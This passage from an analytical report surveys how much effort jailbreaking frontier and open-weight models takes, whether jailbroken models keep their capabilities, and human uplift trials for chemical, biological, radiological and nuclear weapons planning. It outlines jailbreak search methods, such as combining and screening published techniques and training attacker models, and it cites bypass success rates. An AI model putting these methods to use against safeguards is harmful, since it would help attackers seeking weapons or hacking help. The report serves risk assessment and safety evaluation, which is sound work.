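Tulu 3 also became easier to break during training. Template attacks needed 52.4 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate after the model had learned from example answers, 40.9 trillion after the next stage, and 25.7 trillion in the final version. A developer therefore can't rely on tests of an earlier version. Extra safety training on another small model, Qwen3-4B, had mixed effects. Rewriting attacks needed about 40% more operations, but the success rate of search attacks within ten tries rose from 36% to 67%.

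Larger models resisted better, though mainly against search attacks, which take more effort than template attacks. Search attacks took 20 times as much effort against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one, while template attacks took only 2.8 times as much. Within the same model, the effort also varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm.

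These ratios are more useful than the absolute amounts, which are too small to deter anyone. The template attack took half an hour to an hour to run on 200 requests with one graphics card, or at most 18 seconds per request, and the search attack took no more than about three minutes. The count also omits the human work of inventing the attacks, and outsiders can't calculate it for a commercial model without knowing the model's size.

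### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

Effort measured in money is easier to compare with an attacker's budget. FAR.AI's July 2026 price estimates covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI's researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. Their 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

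Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers started with eight requests in each area. They kept the combinations that worked on at least half and repeated the test with 24 new requests. They then ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the area and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of them.

An AI model graded the answers. When FAR.AI compared its grades with human judgements of 600 answers, the model had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

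| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The average cost is the money FAR.AI spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that this cost fell to $24 for Grok 4.5 for hacking alone.

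An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding the first. It multiplied the price of a query by the number of combinations the attacker would try and the number of queries used on each. It assumed the attacker would test each combination on eight requests and, if at least half worked, on about a hundred in total to make sure it was reliable. FAR.AI also adjusted for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are a single weakness.

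By this method, a hacking jailbreak costs $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok's median cost across the five areas ranged from $120 to $925 depending on the attacker's screening procedure, but the ranking of the models never changed. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any particular price.

FAR.AI's technical report doesn't support its announcement's claim that $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. In the report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in *at least one* area. The cost table lists no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in biology, the area where a failure might do the most damage.

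The $14,000 figure also needs careful reading, because FAR.AI inferred it from 1,000 combinations that all failed. FAR.AI couldn't rule out that 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, since a tester would still have about a 5% chance of trying 1,000 at random and finding none. At 0.3%, an attacker would need about 330 attempts on average to find one that worked, which would cost roughly $14,000. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 combinations without success, the figure would have been about twice as high for the same model.

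FAR.AI states several other limits. The prices are for an attacker who already has the toolkit, so they exclude the work of building it, and they are not market prices for jailbreaks. The tests used only short chats, not long tasks for an AI agent, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The attacker's skill also affects how much effort a jailbreak takes. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An expert would probably need far less effort than the published average on either model.

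FAR.AI's most important omission is attacks that change in response to the model's answers. It left these out because they cost much more to run, although it notes that they can be particularly effective against the strongest models. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Nasr and colleagues designed attacks to defeat 12 particular defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of those defences had reported failure rates near zero. Attacks designed to defeat the defences of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could also succeed much more often than FAR.AI's tests suggest.

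### Hours of expert time

Safeguards face a harder test from specialists who change their approach as they go. The UK AI Security Institute records how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The testers broke the earlier model with a technique that was already public, but had to invent one for the later model.

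That is a roughly 40-fold increase in half a year, though it compares only two models. In his December 2025 talk, Davies estimated that recent models from different companies took between about half an hour and five hours to jailbreak. He attributes the progress mainly to investment in safeguards, and doubts that smarter models resist attack simply because they are smarter. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a demanding science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

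Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". His team has spent years attacking leading models and keeps improving its methods, so a jailbreak that took it seven hours in 2025 might have taken longer in 2024. Old results go out of date for the same reason, because a model that once took seven hours to jailbreak might take one today. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, but it doesn't estimate the novice's time, which Clymer and colleagues need for their calculation.

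The results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 9 July, reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing software exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported before launch, but the institute expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

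FAR.AI tested the same model the following week and found nothing. The results are compatible, because FAR.AI used attacks fixed in advance while the institute's testers could adapt theirs. They could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal without this inside access would presumably need longer. But the institute's result is good evidence that usable weaknesses existed, and a buyer who saw only the $14,000 figure would not have known about them.

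OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to about 80 years on a single standard AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking test, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak did little to reduce its ability. A few hours of well-informed human work had exposed weaknesses that remained a problem in every round. Chip hours can't sensibly be converted into expert hours.

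Companies sometimes add up the hours of a group of testers, as Anthropic's researchers did for Constitutional Classifiers, the screening models that the company deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The title of their paper, which *AI Security Leaderboard* cites, refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming". Such a total is hard to compare with the UK institute's figures. A total of 3,000 hours could come from five hundred people who try for six hours each or from two specialists who work full time for nine months. The five hundred may all make the same early mistakes, while the specialists have months to learn from theirs. Davies reports that his team also found a number of attacks on the Constitutional Classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

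### When the attacker is an AI system

A person gets tired or bored after a hundred failed attempts, but software can continue for as long as someone pays to run it, and it can learn from its attempts. *Climbing the Hill* describes an attacking model that initially succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model related to Sol, in 6.1% of cases within ten tries. Further training that rewarded successful attacks raised this to 45.0%. Testing Terra only with the original attacker would have underestimated the trained attacker's success rate by a factor of about seven.

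The attacker that had a 7.3% success rate against Sol was trained on Terra, because the researchers couldn't afford to train it against Sol, which costs considerably more to query. A high price per query therefore provides some protection, at least against attackers with a researcher's budget, but it also makes the model more expensive for everyone else.

These results are for prompt injection, and a trained attacker might do worse at getting weapons instructions past classifiers built to block them. OpenAI reports that its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, is also currently strongest at prompt injection. But a developer cannot use any of the figures for human experts to work out how long its safeguards would last against an AI system that improves with practice.

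### After a technique becomes public

Once a jailbreak is public, other people only need to find it and get it working. FAR.AI says a simple web search of about fifteen minutes can find the building blocks of some jailbreaks that worked in its tests. Its researchers adapted public techniques instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording, and the underlying idea often still worked.

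0DIN, a company that pays people who report jailbreaks, tested how many of the techniques it already knew still work on new models. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The 11 is a minimum, because 0DIN's testing ended early. Although the drop is large, anyone who already knew those 11 techniques didn't need to discover a new one. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, so it and 0DIN were probably counting different things.

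Developers can pay to learn about a jailbreak before it spreads. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The reward gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it privately, but it doesn't measure attacker effort, since someone lucky might find one in an afternoon.

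## Experiments on whether a model's answers help an attacker

A jailbreak can succeed in a test and still produce nothing an attacker could use. FAR.AI, like many other testers, counted harmful answers without checking that they were accurate. Accuracy makes no difference for a rude poem, because the words themselves do the damage, but instructions for a weapon or a break-in have to work to be useful to an attacker.

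Some researchers check whether jailbroken answers are correct. Others give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then compare what the two groups achieve.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

In the early 2020s, researchers often claimed that their jailbreaks worked nearly 100% of the time. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) showed that the usual scoring methods rated jailbreaks as much more successful than human judges did. One reason was that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable.

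Their replacement, StrongREJECT, uses an AI model as a judge. The judge records whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it is. Its instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, are to give the higher score when in doubt. This method penalises vague answers, but a convincing and specific answer can still be wrong.

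Checking directly whether harmful answers are correct is difficult because few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. Even an expert can't tell how much better an answer would have been without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse maths or biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and marked the answers.

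The researchers made the model refuse by giving it a standing instruction, training it further, or rewording arithmetic problems to sound sinister. For the reworded problems, they checked that the model could solve the same problems when they were about harmless subjects such as unicorns. Any remaining errors were therefore likely to come from the jailbreak rather than the rewording.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken:

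Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The calculation leaves out questions the model still refuses, so a weak jailbreak's failure to get an answer isn't counted as a wrong answer.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between attacks. One rewriting attack cut accuracy on school maths by about 90%, while retraining the model to undo its refusals reduced it very little. Even jailbreaks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the harmful-sounding maths questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

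Those models are now old, and newer ones lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic models using five sets of science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%, and it got past the classifiers on the three models that had them 92% to 100% of the time.

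Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from a larger model, but they compared sizes of one older model family, while Zhu and colleagues compared models that differed in much more than size. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker might.

Jailbroken models still perform somewhat worse on harder work. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agent task, the average loss was 40%. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, which seems right because the best attack reduced accuracy so little. OpenAI's hacking test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where a jailbreak barely changed the score, also supports this advice.

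*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many harmful answers in existing tests were wrong, which experiments with harmless questions can't do. It uses an automated checker that splits an answer into steps, looks for evidence on each step online, and tests whether the order makes sense. The paper applies the checker to 245 multi-step answers that four public collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The checker rejected none of the answers in one collection and 22%, 35% and 51% in the other three.

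Their checker also makes mistakes. It accepted 42% of 154 deliberately wrong answers written by models, compared with 96% for StrongREJECT. It also does little to detect missing detail, so an answer can pass without enough detail to act on. The rejection rates are therefore best treated as evidence that many published success rates are too high, not as a correction to those rates.

Wu and colleagues add that a model should refuse some requests, such as those for sexual images of children or threats against a named person, even if its answer would be wrong. An organisation that counted only correct answers would miss these failures. It would also miss bad medical advice, which hurts the user because it is wrong.

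### Planning with a model and planning with a search engine

Even a correct answer may not help someone who could have found it online or who can't follow it. An uplift trial tests this by giving one group a model and the internet, and a second group only the internet. Any difference in how well the groups do the task is the model's contribution. This difference is only a partial guide to q1 − q0, because the participants don't carry out attacks.

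The first such studies found little benefit from access to a model. RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a fictional biological attack, some of them using models from summer 2023. The plans made with models were not significantly better, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's early-2024 study of GPT-4 involved 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

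Anthropic got a different result with its 2025 models. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude 4 model with its safeguards removed. Specialists graded the plans. The average score was 2.53 times the internet-only group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Plans written with Claude also contained far fewer errors that would make them fail.

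According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually able participants could have noticeably changed the averages. The institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, did not credit any of the other six developers it assessed with running a human uplift trial.

In Amazon's much larger trial, Gupta and colleagues asked 527 people with limited training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack set in a fictional scenario. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The model was unreleased, and they don't name it.

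One group of participants planned with the model from the start, and a second used only a search engine. A third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Each group had 35 to 49 people for each type of weapon. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan.

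| Type of weapon | Model-assisted plans whose instructions specialists rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical result shows that good answers alone don't establish uplift. Specialists rated most of the model's instructions as expert-level, but the plans didn't improve enough to pass the test. Amazon added training and filters to deal with the radiological result. When it repeated the trial, the model no longer exceeded any of the limits.

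A finding of "no material uplift" allows for some uplift. A model that greatly helped people starting from scratch but didn't help people revising a plan would not count as giving material uplift under this test, although it could still be dangerous. The grades are also specialists' forecasts, because nobody could carry out the plans.

Reflection, an AI developer, ran a far smaller trial before releasing its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 novices who used either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and the results included a marked outlier.

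Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group with access to only the internet. It also included only 20 people and one virus, so it provides little evidence about unusually capable novices, who matter most.

### Trials with trained biologists

Someone with a biology degree can judge a model's suggestions better than a novice can, but has less left to learn. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with PhD-level training in two trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. One trial asked for a detailed virology protocol and the other for a plan for a biological catastrophe. Participants with a model scored significantly higher than those with only the internet (0.64 against 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1).

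*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that the virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Specialists judged that none of the catastrophe plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

People using Opus 4.6 made more errors than people using the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but in groups this small a difference of one error could easily be chance. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is more than twice as large and therefore more convincing, though it doesn't measure how much either model helps beyond what the internet already provides.

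### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

Two independent studies, both published in February 2026, are the best evidence on novices. They tested similar models and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding or design task each, either with models or with only the internet. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

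With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The odds ratio was a little larger, at 4.16, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87.

On one test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts using only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts. On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than the novices using models, which suggests that people often failed to elicit the models' best answers or didn't trust correct ones.

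Nearly 90% of the novices with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards barely hinder misuse. But the novices were answering test questions, many of which a safeguard might reasonably allow, and a count of refusals would be stronger evidence than a lack of complaints.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, and nobody taught them how to do the experiments.

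The five tasks covered skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

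The model group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and significant. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the model group also reached the step more often than the internet group did.

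Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they fixed in advance.

Those low rates were the trial's main weakness. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It was still far larger than earlier laboratory studies, which had ten participants or fewer. In one of them, an eight-person pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, the company saw no uplift, but everyone, including the people with only the internet,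 did surprisingly well on the basic tasks.

### Why the results disagree

The gap between the two studies of February 2026 most likely comes from the work the participants did. The age of the models can't explain it, because both studies used models from mid-2025, and the choice of novices over experts can't explain it either.

A model can supply a fact or correct a plan, but it can't do the physical work of an experiment. Participants in the laboratory, including those with models, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. A novice is unlikely to notice such errors until the experiment fails.

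Zhang and colleagues' one exception supports this explanation. In a long virology design task, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, which was not a meaningful difference. Everyone doing that task had received the key scientific paper. Once they no longer had to find the information, the models' advantage disappeared. (Zhang and colleagues also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help, so this is only a hint.)

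The 4.16 from the desk study and the 1.42 from the laboratory measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against direct comparisons between written and laboratory studies. It recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. An attacker has to manage all of these, so a large improvement in one may make little difference if another still stops them.

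The review also recommends reporting uplift separately for people with different skills. A lone novice gains mostly information, which they may be unable to use. An organised group can pass the same information to a member who has the skills and a laboratory. A state programme may gain proportionally little because it already has experts, but even a small gain could matter because it has many other resources. The trials with biologists measure part of this, but only on paper, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant experience.

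Old results also lose value as models improve. Anthropic argues that its 2025 planning trial updates RAND's finding because models had become substantially better since then. WDBO reported that in September 2026 the company said its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer be certain of this for its current models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers. A developer releasing a model in December 2026 therefore can't rely on a laboratory trial from summer 2025 to show that the model is safe.

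Differences in safeguards complicate the comparison further. A trial without safeguards measures the most help a model can give, while a trial with them combines the value of the answers with the difficulty of getting them. Measuring the two separately and multiplying them suits the expected-harm formula better. Work by Zhu and colleagues suggests that this causes little error for the strongest models, because a good jailbreak gives the attacker answers nearly as useful as those from an unguarded model.

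### Hacking, fraud and other harms

Controlled experiments on hacking are harder to find. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) is a case study of how AI agents help a novice learn to compete in hacking contests, where players break into practice systems. The agents made it easier to get started by providing an overview and guidance. But a case study can't show how much better a group with AI would do than a group with ordinary tutorials.

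Human trials may matter less for hacking than for biology. An AI agent can run commands and test its own code, so a test of the agent alone can cover much of the attack. Such a test doesn't show whether the attacker can choose a target and profit from a break-in, and a person who can't may gain little from the agent.

None of the trials described here covers fraud, harassment or extremist content, and their results don't apply to those harms. Almost anyone can write a threatening message without help. A model mainly speeds up the writing, so a useful trial would count how many convincing messages each group produces in an hour and how many recipients they fool. For extremist material, researchers would need to measure the effect on readers. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have already run randomised trials on political persuasion, so a method exists, although exposing volunteers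 to real extremist propaganda would raise ethical problems.

### What a null result permits

A null result means that a trial didn't detect a difference, either because there is none or because the trial was too small. If none of ten people completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. If none of a hundred does, it could still be as high as about 3%. Either rate would be far too high for a task that led directly to mass harm.

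An organisation should therefore decide before the trial how much uplift would be too much, then check whether the whole range of plausible results is below that limit. Suppose a developer decides that it needs stronger safeguards if a model doubles a novice's chance of success at laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 is below 2, but the top of the range is 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. If the limit were a tripling, the same result would be reassuring, at least for mid-2025 models, novices and those tasks. (Company policies often use uplift to define capability thresholds, but they don't always state a number.)

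No experiment with volunteers could detect a change as small as 1 in 240,000, the break-even figure in the earlier weapon example. Even a large trial therefore can't settle the final risk, but it can improve the estimate for one part of the calculation, such as the share of people who can complete the laboratory work. The developer should then run the calculation with both the middle and the top of the range for that estimate.

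Written tests are more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a model's poor score on biology tests is a good sign that it adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. The same reasoning applies to tests of people. If a large group of capable participants can't write a workable plan even with a model that has no safeguards, they are unlikely to carry one out. If they can, the developer still doesn't know how they would do in a laboratory, and should keep strong safeguards until it has better evidence.

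## When the same help is available elsewhere

The trials with volunteers mostly compared a model with a search engine. But someone whom one model refuses can also try another model, and anyone can download some of the alternatives. This gives developers and commentators an argument against strict safeguards, the argument from availability. It has four premises:

1. A person whom the model refuses will look for the help somewhere else.
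2. Another source offers help that is just as good.
3. Getting the help there takes no more effort.
4. The harm is the same whoever supplied the help.

If all four are true, refusing prevents little harm. In the earlier formula, q0 is then as high as q1, so the model adds nothing.

A firm worried about its reputation can't rely on the argument that the same help is available elsewhere. DPD was embarrassed because its own chatbot wrote a rude poem, even though anyone can find rude poems online. Availability elsewhere matters for harm to third parties and mass harm, because the damage is the same whichever model helped the attacker.

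Refusing can prevent a lot of harm even when most attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the attackers a model refuses look elsewhere, 75% of those find another source, and the help they get there is 90% as good as the model's. Other sources then replace 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9, or 54%, of the help, so refusing still prevents 46% of the harm. If the $24 million saving in the earlier weapon example had been calculated without accounting for other sources, the corrected saving would be about $11 million a year. If all three figures were 95%, it would be $3.4 million, still more than the $1 million the control might cost.

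Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks open-weight models are now good enough for everyday hacking. Forcing extreme guardrails on the leading AI companies would therefore achieve little, in his view, and governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. His main example is a hacker of doubtful skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren believes the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer.

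Uren cites no test of Qwen on those attacks. The two closed models also flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, so the hacker had little reason to look elsewhere. The case therefore can't show what he would have done after a firm refusal.

### Marginal risk in six steps

In AI policy, the argument usually rests on the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were discussing whether companies should release open-weight models, and compared the risk of deliberate misuse of these models with what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to a policy brief by some of the same researchers.

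Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and the resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Present evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

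Under these steps, it isn't enough to show that a model can produce something dangerous, though analyses often stop there. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against the framework and judged six of them incomplete. They found those six insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but didn't call them wrong.

In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images. People can adapt an open model to produce images of a particular person, and others with no editing skill can then use it on a laptop or a phone. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but they took far more effort, so its availability doesn't show that image models add no risk.

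The low rating for hacking now looks outdated. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find flaws automatically. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers had used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumption behind their rating, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, it is easy to see what needs rechecking.

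They also say that the framework can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits. For the same reason, it can't settle a decision to block an answer. If an attacker can easily switch models, a vaccine researcher whom the first model wrongly refuses often can too, although an employer may forbid staff to use the alternative. The framework's supporters seldom mention that availability therefore reduces the harm done by false refusals as well as the harm that refusing prevents.

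### How readily other models help

Another model is an equal source of harmful help only if its help is as good and as easy to get. Harmful help is easy to get from the leading open-weight models.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, hacking and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but with any of three bypasses it answered 98% to 100% of the requests in each area.

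The quickest bypass took the attacker about 15 minutes and worked every time. It was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it needed no changes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and worked on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did no better six months later. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model answered 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but up to 99.4% when a bypass was used. A buyer who saw only the results for direct requests would have thought both models very safe.

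Anthropic's researchers got similar results for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution, but the non-profit SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the previous model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology.

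An attacker who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can also switch to a less protected closed model, since the jailbreak prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* differ more than a hundredfold. None of the closed models that FAR.AI priced had a universal jailbreak for biology, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about as easy to bypass in biology as in other areas.

Open-weight models are also often cheaper to use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that running a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised rates. If anything, the assumption that getting help elsewhere takes equal effort overstates the effort for anyone willing to settle for these models.

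### How good the alternatives are

Researchers usually express the difference in quality as a lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's files on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because the leading open-weight score had not risen since. An estimated lag is therefore shortest on the day of a strong open-weight release and grows until the next one.

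AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests, while Epoch AI combines the results of many. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's approach to hacking alone.

| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
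| Epoch AI | May | Average of the best since January | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

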